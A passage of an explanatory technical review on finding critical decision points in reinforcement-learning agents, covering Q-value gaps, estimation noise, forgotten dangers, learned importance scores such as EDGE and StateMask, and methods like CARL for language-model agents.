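A Q-value is an average over everything that might happen after an action, so ordinary gains can offset a small chance of disaster. Suppose one of two actions always returns 9. The other returns 10 in 99 cases out of 100 and −90 in the other case. Its average is 9.9 − 0.9 = 9, the same as for the safe action, so the gap is zero.

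The range between the best and worst Q-values is also zero here, because each Q-value already averages over possible outcomes. The range does help when many harmless actions dilute the effect of one disastrous action on the average.

One could argue that the gap is correct. If the reward function really expresses what people want, then the extra point in the other cases makes up for a 1 per cent chance of −90, and the choice doesn't matter. Someone who disagrees should change the reward. With a disaster worth −900, the risky action would be worth only 0.9, and the gap would be about 4. This argument is convincing when people can say how bad a disaster is compared with everyday gains. It is less convincing for a car, whose passengers might refuse to trade a risk of death for any number of slightly faster journeys.

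Another fix is to score each action by the average of its worst outcomes. If that means the worst 1 per cent, the safe action scores 9 and the risky one −90, so the gap between the best and average scores is 49.5. If it means the worst 5 per cent, the risky action scores −10, because the average now includes four good results for each disaster, and the gap falls to 9.5. Someone has to choose the percentage, and the choice can change which states count as critical.

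The agent must also learn the whole distribution of returns, not just their average, which takes more data. Even in a simulator, it needs about 300 trials of the risky action for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the disaster at least once. A separate estimate of the probability of disaster, like the one for sepsis patients, removes the need to choose a percentage and prevents ordinary gains from cancelling out the risk. But it takes just as many trials to detect a rare event, and this method treats all disasters as equally bad.

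### Situations the recording never reached

The performance difference lemma partly justifies scoring only the states in a recording, as Huang and colleagues did, because a state the agent never visits adds nothing to its performance shortfall. This holds only while the agent keeps meeting the same situations, so a recording made on dry roads is a poor guide to decisions on ice.

The agent's own behaviour can also keep important states out of the recording. Kakade and Langford give an example with two states, where the agent at first spends 80 per cent of its time in one and 20 per cent in the other. As a standard training method improves the agent's behaviour in the first state, the second state's share falls to about one step in 10 million. Training then stalls for a very long time, because the agent can't improve further without learning how to act in the second state, which it now rarely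 visits. A recording of 10,000 steps from that period would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including the second state, even though the gap there might be large.

Recordings of someone else's behaviour aren't a safe substitute for the agent's own, because the agent may end up in different states. An inspector who scores only the states that a careful human driver meets could miss states that a careless agent reaches. Viano and colleagues prove that, for the same reason, some methods for learning values from recorded expert runs can leave the learner worse than the expert, even with unlimited recordings.

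Kakade and Langford address this problem in training by restarting the agent in states drawn from a more even spread. They prove a limit on how far the resulting policy can fall short of optimal, and this limit gets looser as restarts in states that an optimal policy visits often become rarer. An inspector could borrow the idea by scoring some states from ordinary driving and others from restarts. This requires a simulator that can start in any state, and someone has to choose the spread. If the spread is too even, the list fills up with scenes that never happen, such as a car already sideways across two lanes.

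Searching for failures is more direct. A program can vary the positions and speeds of the other cars and keep the scenes where the policy-weighted loss is highest. With exact optimal values, every loss above zero is a real mistake by the standard of the reward. A search for large gaps would also return many scenes that the agent handles perfectly. Searching for failures requires many simulated scenes and can't prove that no failures remain. It also doesn't show how often a scene occurs in real traffic, so a mistake that happens once in a million journeys can rank above one that happens every day.

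## What happens when the agent's own value estimates are wrong?

Agents learn their Q-values from limited experience, so any errors in those values carry over to the gap. Using the gap to choose which decisions a person inspects is also circular, because the choice depends on the network being inspected. If a self-driving car never encountered a pedestrian in training, its critic has had no chance to learn that braking is better than holding speed when one steps out. It may rate the two actions about equally, in which case the gap is close to zero and the inspector never sees the scene.

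Suppose a car is behind the braking vehicle, and the true values are 10 for braking and −10 for holding speed. The table shows three sets of estimates that the car's critic might have learned. The car always takes the action with the highest estimate.

| Estimates (brake, hold speed) | What the car does | Estimated gap | Estimated policy-weighted loss | Real loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, −10 | Brakes | 10 | 0 | 0 |
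| 9, 9.4 | Holds speed | 0.2 | 0 | 20 |
| −10, 10 | Holds speed | 10 | 0 | 20 |

In the last row, the critic has the values backwards, but the gap is still large. An inspector shown the scene would notice that the car does the wrong thing. The gap can therefore expose a serious mistake as long as the critic has learned that the choice matters. The middle row is more dangerous because the car crashes and the gap gives no warning.

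With exact values, the policy-weighted loss was the better guide to where an agent loses return. Here it is zero in every row. A policy that always picks its highest estimated Q-value gives that action a probability of 1, so only one term of the sum remains:

L(s) = 1 × [highest estimate − highest estimate] = 0

An agent that always takes its highest-rated action has an estimated loss of zero in every state, however badly it plays. If every estimate of an action's optimal value is within e of its true value, the chosen action can be worse than the best one by up to 2e, because its own estimate may be e too high and the best action's e too low. All of this agent's losses come from errors in its estimates, so they can't be detected from those estimates. For a policy that sometimes takes lower-rated actions, the estimated loss is above zero, but it measures only how far the policy departs from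 its critic's ranking.

### False alarms from noise

Errors can also make a harmless state look critical. Suppose all n actions in a state are equally good, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The mean estimate is correct in expectation, but the highest estimate is usually too high because it belongs to the action with the most positive error. The expected gap between the two is therefore σ times the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution.

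| Number of actions | True gap | Expected estimated gap | Expected estimated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.56σ | 1.13σ |
| 4 | 0 | 1.03σ | 2.06σ |
| 9 | 0 | 1.49σ | 2.97σ |
| 18 | 0 | 1.82σ | 3.64σ |

An Atari controller has up to 18 actions, so noise in the Q-value estimates can by itself produce a sizeable gap between the best and the average. Noise inflates the range between the highest and lowest estimates by twice as much, because the lowest is too low by as much as the highest is too high.

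Noise has much less effect where one action really is far better. If four actions have true values of 10, 0, 0 and 0 and σ is 1, the good action almost always has the highest estimate, and the expected gap stays at about 7.5. So noise raises the scores of harmless states towards those of important ones.

Estimation noise can change how states rank if it is larger in some states than in others. An agent's estimates are usually less accurate in states it has rarely visited. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ = 3 in an unfamiliar state with four equally good actions, the expected gap there is 3.09. In a familiar state where the actions are worth 10, 6, 6 and 6, the gap is 3. The unfamiliar state would then often rank higher, even though the choice of action doesn't matter there. An inspector might still want to know that the agent is in unfamiliar territory, but she would be looking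 because the score wrongly marked the decision as high-stakes.

These figures assume independent errors, but a neural network's errors are usually correlated. An error that shifts all the estimates in a state equally leaves the gap unchanged. Neighbouring steering angles also tend to have similar errors, so dividing the steering range more finely adds less noise than the formula suggests.

### Agents that unlearn a danger

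A critic can also learn about a danger and later forget it. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues trained Q-networks in two simulators and tracked the variance of the Q-values across actions during training. One simulator is a maze where the agent must go through a narrow passage between two cliffs. The passage is 0.3 units high and each move covers 0.5 units, so moving up or down inside it takes the agent over a cliff. Falling gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode, while reaching the goal gives a reward of 10.

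The researchers compared two schedules for reducing exploration, the share of moves the agent makes at random. One followed a fixed exponential curve. The other, the adaptive schedule, reduced exploration only when the agent's average reward reached a new best. They trained five agents on each schedule for 2,000 episodes and saved a copy of each agent every 100 episodes.

In heatmaps of one agent from each group, the high scores around the passage faded between episodes 200 and 1,900 in the agent with the fixed schedule but remained in the one with the adaptive schedule. Rewards levelled off after about 1,200 episodes in both groups, with no significant difference between them, so tracking reward alone would not have revealed the fading.

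A state's true criticality can change with the policy, so a lower score isn't always an error. In this passage, though, a move up or down ends the episode with a reward of −1 however well the agent plays elsewhere. As the agent gets better at reaching the goal, the correct move becomes more valuable and the true variance should grow. The fading scores must therefore come from errors in the estimates.

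Agents on the fixed schedule entered the passage about 5,700 times on average, compared with 6,033 for those on the adaptive schedule, so a lack of visits doesn't explain the loss. Once inside, agents on the fixed schedule chose more evenly among the four directions and kept trying the two fatal ones until about episode 750. Agents on the adaptive schedule mostly moved left and right, which kept them in the passage longer. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues suggest that this more targeted experience preserved the scores. But they also argue that an agent must learn the consequences of wrong actions, and the agents that forgot were the ones that chose more evenly among all four moves, including the fatal ones.

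One likely contributor is that an agent that has stopped falling collects no new data about falls. These agents learned from a memory of their latest 50,000 steps, so it eventually lost the old falls. The estimates for the fatal moves could then drift without affecting the agent's behaviour. Suppose that moving right, left, up and down have values of 9, 8.8, −1 and −1, which makes the gap 5.05. If the last two estimates drift up to 8, the gap falls to 0.55, but the agent still moves right and earns the same reward. The experiment didn't test this explanation, which also doesn't account for why the adaptive agents remembered, although their exploration rate fell even faster.

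The second simulator was a highway where the car could change lanes in either direction, speed up, slow down or do nothing. The researchers again trained five agents on each schedule, this time for 50,000 steps, and calculated the variance in four hand-built traffic situations where the car had little room. With the fixed schedule, the average variance rose for roughly the first 1,000 episodes and then declined in all four situations, while the reward continued to improve. With the adaptive schedule, the average variance kept rising in three situations but fell in the fourth after episode 1,500. Both groups ended with similar rewards.

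Unlike the decline in the passage, part of the decline on the highway could be correct. A car that has learned to recover from a bad lane change has less to lose by making one. The high scores that remained are also questionable. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues warn that high variance may reflect the network's uncertainty, and the five adaptive agents differed widely in the situation where their scores rose most sharply. The experiments show that scores can decline without a drop in reward, but with five agents per group, they are weaker evidence that the adaptive schedule prevents this.

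### Should anyone trust an agent whose critical states make no sense?

Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues prefer the agents that kept their high scores because they consider them more trustworthy at the same level of reward. In 2018, Huang and colleagues had left open whether people should trust a policy that performs very well in training but has the wrong critical states. Their "hunch" was that people shouldn't, because such a policy probably hasn't understood the task and will fail in some situations outside its training.

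There is a good argument for the hunch when the agent chooses actions by comparing its Q-values. In the invented maze example, the estimates started at 9 for moving right and −1 for moving up. An unfamiliar input, such as a slightly different wall colour, would have to distort the difference between them by more than 10 before the agent stepped off the cliff. After the estimates drift to 9 and 8, a distortion of just over 1 is enough, even though the agent still behaves the same way in training.

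The argument is weaker when a separate policy network chooses the actions. The critic helps to train that network, but the finished agent can run without it, so implausible scores may mean only that the critic is poor. Even when the values do choose the actions, the agent only needs to give the best action the highest value, so it can play well even if the gaps between its values are badly wrong. For instance, the Pong agent of Grushin and colleagues won by nearly the maximum margin although its scores seemed to understate the importance of some situations.

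Of Huang and colleagues' two driving policies, the one with implausible critical states was the one that failed in simple traffic. This fits the hunch, but it is only one comparison, and that policy also crashed slightly more often overall.

To test directly whether implausible critical states predict failure, experimenters could take many agents that earn the same reward but differ in how plausible their critical states are. They would put each agent in situations it hadn't met in training and check whether those with implausible critical states fail more often. The ten maze agents would be convenient to start with, for example by nudging each one off course just before the passage. Neither research team ran such a test. On the present evidence, an implausible critical state is a good reason to test the agent in that scene and others like it, but not enough to reject an agent that passes.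 A plausible list doesn't prove that the agent is safe either, since it can't include a danger that the critic never learned.

### Using more than one critic

Noise is the easiest of these errors to reduce. A developer can train several critics from different random starting points and average their estimates. If the errors of k critics are independent, averaging divides the standard deviation of the error by the square root of k. With five such critics, the expected gap in a harmless state with four actions falls from 1.03σ to 0.46σ.

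Comparing the critics also helps show when a high score may reflect uncertainty. If five critics give gaps between 4.8 and 5.2, the score is unlikely to be random noise. If the gaps run from 0.5 to 9, the average may be the same, but the inspector has reason to treat it with caution. A developer who keeps only the lowest estimate for each action, as Ciftci and colleagues did with two critics for SCRIM, loses this information. Taking the lowest estimate also reduces noise less than averaging does. If two independent estimates each have a standard deviation of σ, the lower one has a standard deviation of 0.83σ, compared with 0.71σ for their average.

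Averaging several critics doesn't remove errors they have in common. If none of their training data includes a pedestrian, they may all rate braking and holding speed about equally when one appears. They might disagree instead, which would be a useful warning, but this isn't guaranteed.

A better remedy for forgotten dangers is to train a new critic on new data. The developer freezes the agent, makes it occasionally take a random action, and trains the critic on the results. In the maze, the new data would include falls again, which could restore the high scores around the passage. A new critic would also make the policy-weighted loss useful, because the values would no longer come from the network that picks the actions. If the new critic rates braking at 10 and holding speed at −10, a car that holds speed has an estimated loss of 20, whatever values its own network assigns.

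This takes extra interaction with the environment, including deliberately bad actions, so it usually requires a simulator. The new critic also learns only about situations that occur during those runs, so its estimates involving pedestrians would be no better than the old critic's unless someone put pedestrians in the simulator.

### Scores learned from how episodes ended

Another approach is to find the moments that best explain an episode's result, without using Q-values. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides these methods into those that use recorded episodes and those that interact with the environment.

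*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses only recorded states, actions and rewards, so an inspector can apply it without access to the agent's networks. It fits a model that predicts the final reward of an episode. A neural network summarises each time step, and a Gaussian process, a statistical model that ties together the outputs for similar inputs, captures relationships between steps and between episodes. The last stage of the model is a weighted sum over the time steps, where each step's weight is its importance.

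In the basic version, the weights are the same for every episode, so each weight applies to a position in the recording, such as the 50th step, regardless of what happens there. To explain a particular episode, Guo and colleagues add the steps that correlate strongly with the highly weighted ones.

They tested the scores on three games by finding the 30 steps that were most often important in 2,000 won episodes, then forcing the agent to act randomly at those steps in 500 new games. In Pong, this lowered the agent's win rate by 65 percentage points, compared with 20 to 30 for four other ways of choosing steps. In two games between simulated humanoids, the win rate fell by 35 points, compared with 34 for the best alternative, and by 43 points, compared with 41. None of the alternatives used Q-values, because the method is meant for cases where they aren't available.

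Guo and colleagues also tried to repair the agents. They replayed lost games up to the important steps, tried random actions there, and stored any that led to a win. Using the stored actions in new games raised win rates by only 1 to 3 percentage points.

A model that predicts results may also point to the wrong moment. In a lost game of Pong, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, when the agent misses the ball. Those steps reveal who wins the point, but by then it may be too late for any action to matter. The decision that mattered could be an earlier move that left the paddle out of position. Accurate Q-values don't have this problem, because they compare the available actions directly. *Backward explanations via redefinition of predicates* (2024) separately objects that EDGE measures importance only for the final reward. Someone who wants to know what led to a near miss needs a different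 method.

### How EDGE fared in a later test

Some of the same researchers later found that EDGE works poorly in several games. In *StateMask*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a second agent that decides at each step whether to replace the first agent's action with a random one. The second agent learns to replace as many actions as possible without changing the total reward, and the steps it leaves alone count as critical.

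The researchers compared StateMask with EDGE and with a score called LazyMDP, the highest Q-value minus the expected Q-value. The paper doesn't specify how it weights the actions in that expectation, but with equal weights the score would equal the Q-value gap. The table shows how many percentage points the agent's win rate fell when the researchers interfered with its actions at the 10 per cent of steps that each method rated highest. DouDizhu is a card game, and in You-Shall-Not-Pass a runner tries to get past a blocker.

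| Game | EDGE | Highest minus expected Q-value | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 63.0 | 36.2 | 84.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 2.6 | 28.9 | 35.9 |
| Connect 4 | 33.3 | 22.6 | 35.4 |
| DouDizhu | 0.3 | 25.2 | 29.9 |
| StarCraft II | 70.0 | 72.0 | 83.0 |

EDGE had almost no effect in two of the games. In one of them, You-Shall-Not-Pass, Guo and colleagues had reported a drop of 35 points, though with a different number of steps. Cheng and colleagues argue that EDGE's statistical model can't handle long episodes. The score based on Q-values did clearly better than EDGE in those two games and clearly worse in Pong and Connect 4, so learning from results isn't always more reliable than using the agent's own values.

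StateMask had the largest effect in every game, although its lead over EDGE in Connect 4 is within the variation between runs. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Q-values are less precise because a value network tends to give similar outputs for consecutive states. This makes it hard to tell the decisive step from the steps around it.

The paper's other baseline, which ranks states by their value V(s), did much worse in some games and lowered the Pong win rate by only 0.4 points. Cheng and colleagues attribute this ranking method to Amir and Amir and to Huang and colleagues, but both works compare the values of different actions, so the baseline's weak result isn't evidence against using the Q-value gap.

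StateMask also addresses a weakness of tests that interfere only at high-scoring steps. It randomizes the low-scoring steps during training, so the total reward would change if many of them were important. Across ten games, the total changed by about 5 per cent on average and 15 per cent at most. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that two important steps in one episode could both go unnoticed if randomizing one helps the agent and randomizing the other hurts it, because the effects can cancel out. The method also needs an environment in which random actions are safe.

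### Finding critical moments from video alone

The Deep State Identifier requires even less information than EDGE. Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, use only video frames and each episode's return, without the actions. One network learns to predict the return from the video. A second network, the detector, gives each frame a score between 0 and 1. Its training has three aims:

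- the high-scoring frames should be enough to predict the return
- there should be as few of them as possible
- the remaining frames should be of little use for predicting it

In a grid world where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a ball, the researchers compared the detector's scores with frames that people had marked as critical. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 80 per cent, compared with 69 per cent when it was trained with only the first aim. The detector's scores also depended on earlier events. Frames around the opening of a door scored 0.81 on average when the agent had the key and 0.67 when it didn't.

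In Pong, interfering with the agent's actions in the 30 states the detector scored highest lowered the agent's win rate by 78 points. Training the detector on videos of several different agents increased the drop to 86 points. Liu and colleagues compare these figures with the 65 points that Guo and colleagues reported for EDGE, without measuring it again themselves. Interfering in 30 randomly chosen states lowered the win rate by 55 points, so much of the apparent success in this test comes from interfering 30 times in a short stretch of play, and less from choosing the right moments.

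The detector was then tested on agents whose videos it hadn't seen in training. The table shows the drop in win rate in percentage points.

| How the new agent differed | 30 random states | Detector trained on one agent | Detector trained on several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting point | 63 | 31 | 85 |
| Amount of training | 50 | 31 | 84 |
| Network design | 50 | 40 | 77 |

The detector trained on one agent did worse than random selection on every kind of new agent. This matters even if you inspect only one system, because further training can turn it into a different agent. Training on videos of varied agents solved the problem in Pong, probably because together they covered more of the possible situations.

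Scores learned from results don't use the agent's Q-values, but they depend just as much on what the recordings contain. If no recorded drive includes a pedestrian, neither EDGE nor the Deep State Identifier can learn that such a scene affects the return. If the car always stops in time for pedestrians, these scenes may still not help predict the return, because they never lead to a crash.

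## Can the same idea be applied to language-model agents?

Language-model agents usually have no Q-values either. Such an agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a search engine or a web browser. The model writes text, software runs any tool call in it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes again. The state is everything in the input so far, and an action is the next piece of text the model writes. The return is often 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails.

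*CARL* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to find out where Ruth Scurr's husband studied. The agent searches for her husband's university, reads that she was married to the political theorist John Dunn, searches for his education, opens the page about him and answers King's College, Cambridge. A badly chosen search could lead it to the wrong person, but once it has the right page open, it has little left to decide. So the intuition that some decisions matter more than others still applies to this agent, even though the Q-value formula for critical states doesn't.

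### Why the formula doesn't carry over

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible texts of ten tokens, too many to average over. The average would also be useless, because nearly all of these texts are gibberish, and a gibberish search wastes a turn in any state. The gap would mostly measure how much the agent loses by wasting a turn, rather than how much depends on choosing between two sensible searches.

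Most work on training search agents uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which doesn't use a critic. The agent attempts the same question several times. Each attempt gets a score equal to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the attempt receives that score. If three attempts out of four succeed, training reinforces every step in those three, including any pointless searches. Some researchers train value models for language-model agents, but someone inspecting an agent can't count on having one.

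The workable alternative is to sample several actions from the model, run each to the end of the task, and compare how often they succeed. The average over sampled actions estimates the value of the agent's own policy, so the best minus the average estimates the policy-weighted loss rather than the original gap. If the model never samples the right action, the estimate misses the loss from not taking it.

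### What the samples cost

Suppose someone samples eight actions in one state and runs each of them to the end 16 times, which takes 128 runs. If an action succeeds half the time, its estimated success rate has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 16) = 0.125

Two equally good actions could easily get estimates of 0.4 and 0.6. Noise alone would make the best of eight equally good actions look about 0.18 better than their average. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs, which means 512 for the state and 2,560 for an answer with five such steps. Each run must also start from a saved state, which is simple when the agent searches a fixed copy of Wikipedia but impossible once it has sent a real email.

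Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Critical-State RL*, use eight actions with only four runs each, and correct for the noise. They measure the variance between the actions' average rewards. Part of that variance is left over from chance events after the action, and its expected size is the variance within an action divided by the number of runs, m. They therefore subtract it:

action variance ≈ variance between action averages − (average variance within actions) / m

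If every action succeeds half the time, averages of four runs have a variance of 0.0625 by chance. The correction subtracts 0.0625 on average, which leaves the correct value of zero. Chen and colleagues also show that running each action more times can't make up for testing too few actions, because some error remains no matter how precisely one measures the same eight actions.

The highest average has no equally simple correction. One option is to pick the best action with half of the runs and estimate its value with the other half. This stops harmless states from looking important, but each estimate uses fewer runs.

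### CARL: training on the steps that matter

Shen and colleagues got by with one run per action by letting chance act at a single step. They define the criticality of a state as

C(s) = standard deviation of the final reward, with the action in s drawn from the policy

After that action, the model always picks the most probable next token, so repeating the run would normally give the same result. But one run doesn't reveal an action's chance of success. If two actions normally succeed 55 and 45 per cent of the time, one run of each might give one success and one failure, making the state look as critical as one where the choice fully determines the outcome.

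They measured 294 states from 70 questions. In more than half, resampling the action had almost no effect on the reward. In about 10 per cent, the standard deviation of the reward was above 0.4. Because the reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, and a value above 0.4 means that each reward followed more than a fifth of the sampled actions. States before searching or opening a page had higher standard deviations than those before reading or answering, and early states tended to have higher ones than later states. For this kind of task, the results support the assumption that most decisions hardly matter, at least among the actions the agent would take.

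Measuring criticality this way is still too slow for training, so Shen and colleagues use entropy as a stand-in. They take the negative log-probability of each sampled action, divide it by the number of tokens so that longer texts don't automatically score higher, and average the results. High-criticality states had higher entropy than low-criticality ones (p = 0.002). The reported effect size, a Cliff's delta of 0.42, means that a randomly chosen high-criticality state would have higher entropy than a randomly chosen low-criticality one about 71 per cent of the time. That is accurate enough for directing thousands of samples, but it would often be wrong about a single step. Entropy also rises when the model can word the same search in several ways, even though the wording may not affect the answer.

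Training then works as follows:

1. The agent answers a question from the start, either once or eight times, depending on the version.
2. For each state it reached, the program divides the number of actions sampled there by the state's entropy. It returns to the state with the lowest ratio, samples another action and runs the agent to the end. It does this 16 times.
3. The program values each state at the average of the states that follow it. An action's credit is the value after it minus the value before it.
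4. The model learns only from actions in states where the program sampled at least two.

Suppose two states have entropies of 0.6 and 0.2, with one sampled action each. Their ratios of sampled actions to entropy are about 1.7 and 5, so the next sample comes from the first state. Its ratio reaches 5 once it has three sampled actions.

The third step averages over actions rather than runs, so that an action doesn't count for more just because the program explored it more often. If one action leads to three successful runs and another to a single failure, the state's value is 0.5, even though three-quarters of the runs succeeded.

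The table compares CARL with GRPO. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, and F1 measures the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, averaged over seven question sets.

| Model | F1 with GRPO | F1 with CARL | Actions used for updates, GRPO | Actions used for updates, CARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 33.3 | 34.0 | 32.9 | 32.0 |
| 7B | 46.3 | 48.5 | 55.3 | 31.2 |
| 4B reasoning model, up to 10 actions | 57.0 | 58.4 | 80.9 | 32.0 |
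| 4B reasoning model, up to 32 actions | 57.4 | 59.2 | 115.2 | 32.0 |

CARL does better in every row while learning from fewer actions (72 per cent fewer in the last row). The gains are modest. Shen and colleagues report that those for the 4B model are statistically significant, but they repeated the evaluation four times, not the training, so a second training run might differ by more than their p-values indicate. Learning from fewer actions also saves little computing when the agent still has to carry out as many to collect the data. With up to 10 actions, training the 4B model took 404 GPU hours instead of 423. A lighter version that starts from one full attempt took 253 hours and still scored 57.6.

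The best evidence for the entropy signal comes from a version of the method that returned to randomly chosen states. It scored 56.2, compared with 58.4 for the full method and 57.0 for GRPO. Extra samples therefore helped when the method chose steps by entropy, but not when it chose them at random.

Entropy can also be measured for single tokens. In *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (2025), Dong and colleagues branch the agent's runs partway through because token entropy often rises after a tool call. Shen and colleagues adapted that method to their search task, where it scored 57.7. This is too close to CARL's score to show which kind of entropy works better.

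### Low entropy or high?

Shen and colleagues look for critical states where entropy is high, while Huang and colleagues look where it is low. Both can be right, because their agents learned differently and the teams compare different actions.

Huang and colleagues' cars earned a bonus for acting randomly, which made a strong preference for one action a sign of high stakes. The GRPO objective has no such bonus, so a language model trained with it isn't rewarded for spreading its probability over equally good actions. If it does spread its probability over several actions, that may be because training hasn't determined which one works.

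The other difference is that the Q-value gap includes actions the agent never takes, while CARL's criticality depends only on those the agent samples. The table shows the effect for the car behind the braking vehicle, with the same values of 10 and −10 as before.

| Chance that the car brakes | Q-value gap | Policy entropy | Standard deviation over the car's own actions | Policy-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
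| 99.9% | 10 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.33 | 6 | 2 |
| 50% | 10 | 0.69 | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.33 | 6 | 18 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 19.98 |

An agent that nearly always takes the same action has low entropy and a low standard deviation, whatever the alternatives are worth. So the link between entropy and criticality in CARL is partly built into the definition. But high entropy doesn't imply high criticality. A driver who is equally likely to choose either of two equally good lanes has an entropy of 0.69 and a standard deviation of zero.

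If the cars had learned with a modest entropy bonus and accurate values, only the first row could occur, and low entropy would correctly mark the state as critical. Without that guarantee, low entropy fits the first and last rows equally well. An inspector who doesn't know how an agent learned can't assume either sign is right, and would have to check by running alternatives from a few high-entropy and low-entropy states.

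CARL also handles the case in the last row badly. Shen and colleagues concede that if the model is confident in a wrong action, their method won't explore the alternatives and will be less effective than GRPO. They recommend supervised training first for models that start out weak.

One of the paper's examples shows an ordinary error of this kind. The question was who is married to the performer of a certain song, and the performer was Rosanne Cash. An agent trained with GRPO found that she had married Rodney Crowell in 1979, wrote that there was no sign of any other spouse, and gave his name. The agent trained with CARL searched once more and found her second husband, John Leventhal.

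The signal may also weaken as training succeeds. The entropy of the CARL agent kept rising during training, which Shen and colleagues attribute to leaving unimportant actions alone. If the agent becomes consistent in its important choices but stays random in its harmless ones, a growing share of the high-entropy states will be harmless.

### Which steps can training improve?

Chen and colleagues don't use entropy. They want to know, before any training, which of an agent's steps would benefit from it. They give each candidate step a local reward, based on what the agent does there and shortly afterwards, and impose three conditions:

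- The local reward must capture everything the action contributes to the final result.
- The best action's average reward must exceed the average under a reference policy by a set margin. They call this difference headroom.
- The average reward must vary among the actions the model itself takes.

Headroom measures room for improvement. Like the Q-value gap, it compares the best Q-value with an average, but it weights each action in that average by how often the reference policy takes it. If the reference is the agent's own policy, headroom is the policy-weighted loss.

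Among the steps that meet the conditions, they choose the one with the highest action variance, the quantity they estimate with eight actions and four runs. Variance was a poor measure of stakes when only one of many actions works, but here it answers a different question. Chen and colleagues prove that if training may change the action probabilities only slightly, the largest possible gain in average reward is about

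√(2 × ε × action variance)

where ε limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old probabilities, a standard measure of how much they differ. If the model almost never finds the one action that works, the variance is small, and so is the gain from a small change. If it never finds it, there is nothing for training on its own samples to reinforce.

An early experiment shows the reason for separating an action's effect from later chance. In one group of runs, the model made the same correct choice every time, declining to act because it lacked the necessary tool. The rewards still ranged from 0 to 1 because they also depended on what the model did later. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group, so a common filter keeps groups whose rewards vary. It would have kept these runs as useful training data, although they contained no information about the choice.

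Chen and colleagues ran their main test on Gemma-4-26B-A4B, an open model, using two kinds of task from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark for tool use. In missing-function tasks, the user asks for something that needs a tool the model doesn't have until the next turn. The model must wait and make the call once the tool arrives. In missing-argument tasks, the model has the tool but the user hasn't yet supplied a necessary detail, and the typical error is to act too soon. Chen and colleagues trained the model separately on its response before the missing tool or detail arrived and on its response afterwards. They measured accuracy on 200 tasks of each kind.

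| Task and response trained | Action variance before training | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing function, after the tool arrives | 0.0267 | 14% | 28.3% |
| Missing function, before | 0.0103 | 14% | 9.5% |
| Missing argument, before the detail arrives | 0.0361 | 43.5% | 47.3% |
| Missing argument, after | 0.0000 | 43.5% | 44.5% |

In both kinds of task, training helped more at the response with the higher variance. The missing-function result is convincing, since accuracy doubled with training at the higher-variance response and fell with training at the other. The missing-argument results differ by less than three points, or about six tasks, and Chen and colleagues treat that gain only as an indication of the direction. With two responses per kind of task, choosing at random would have picked the better one in both a quarter of the time. The variance also did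 not indicate that training before the tool arrived would do harm.

The right step to train on depends on the model as well as the task. Chen and colleagues trained another model, Nemotron, on the response before the tool arrived, and its accuracy on missing-function tasks rose from 40.8 to 45.2 per cent. They didn't train it on the other response for comparison.

Some mistakes can be scored without running the task to the end, such as repeating a tool call that has already returned a usable result. In logs of real use, Nemotron did this in 30 per cent of the flagged steps, compared with 0.61 per cent for GPT-4.1. A program can detect a repeat from the log alone, so a local reward based on this check doesn't need to be averaged over later chance events.

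*Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) looks for steps in failed runs where a different action turns failure into success, and trains the model to prefer the successful action. Chen and colleagues say that an expert proposes the alternatives and the agent continues from there. This can reveal errors the agent makes confidently, because the right action doesn't have to be among the agent's own samples. But a single success after the change is weak evidence that the new action caused it if the agent sometimes succeeds from that state anyway.

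### Comparing the agent with an improved version of itself

*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) also measures room for improvement, but with far fewer runs. After the agent finishes a run, a language model acting as a reflector reads what happened from a given state onwards and writes advice for that state. The program adds this advice to the agent's prompt and records how the agent's action probabilities change. The method treats actions that become more probable as better than the agent's average, and those that become less probable as worse.

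To find critical states, the paper compares the agent's original policy π₀ with an improved policy π′, built from these estimated advantages:

score(s) = Σ π′(a | s) × log [π′(a | s) / π₀(a | s)]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, and it is large where the agent would have to change most. For the five drivers in the earlier table, with exact advantages and the paper's scaling parameter set to 1, the improved driver almost always brakes, so the scores from the best driver to the worst are 0.001, 0.11, 0.69, 2.3 and 6.9. Unlike entropy, this score separates a driver who is confident and right from one who is confident and wrong. In practice, this works only if the reflector identifies the mistake and its advice changes what the agent would do.

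The paper tests the score in a corridor of ten cells, where the agent must fetch a key from one end and unlock a door at the other. The corridor is small enough that the researchers could calculate the true advantages. True criticality, as they define it, peaks where the agent should pick up the key and again at a state on the way there, where this particular agent tends to go wrong. The method found both peaks. When the researchers showed a language model 1,000 runs and asked it directly which states were critical, it found only the key pickup, which is obviously important. Finding the other state requires attention to how this agent behaves.

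About ten runs gave advantage estimates as accurate as those from about 1,000 runs with ordinary averaging. This reduction comes from the language model's prior knowledge of keys and doors, so it may be smaller in an unfamiliar task. The count of ten runs also excludes the work of writing the advice. The method as tested needs a short list of possible actions, which is available when moving through a corridor but not when using a search engine.

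As a training method, it did well in four tasks in BabyAI, a simulated grid world with six actions. It needed about a tenth as many steps as a language model trained with proximal policy optimization. In one of these tasks it still worked when 30 per cent of the feedback was wrong.

### When to ask for a second opinion

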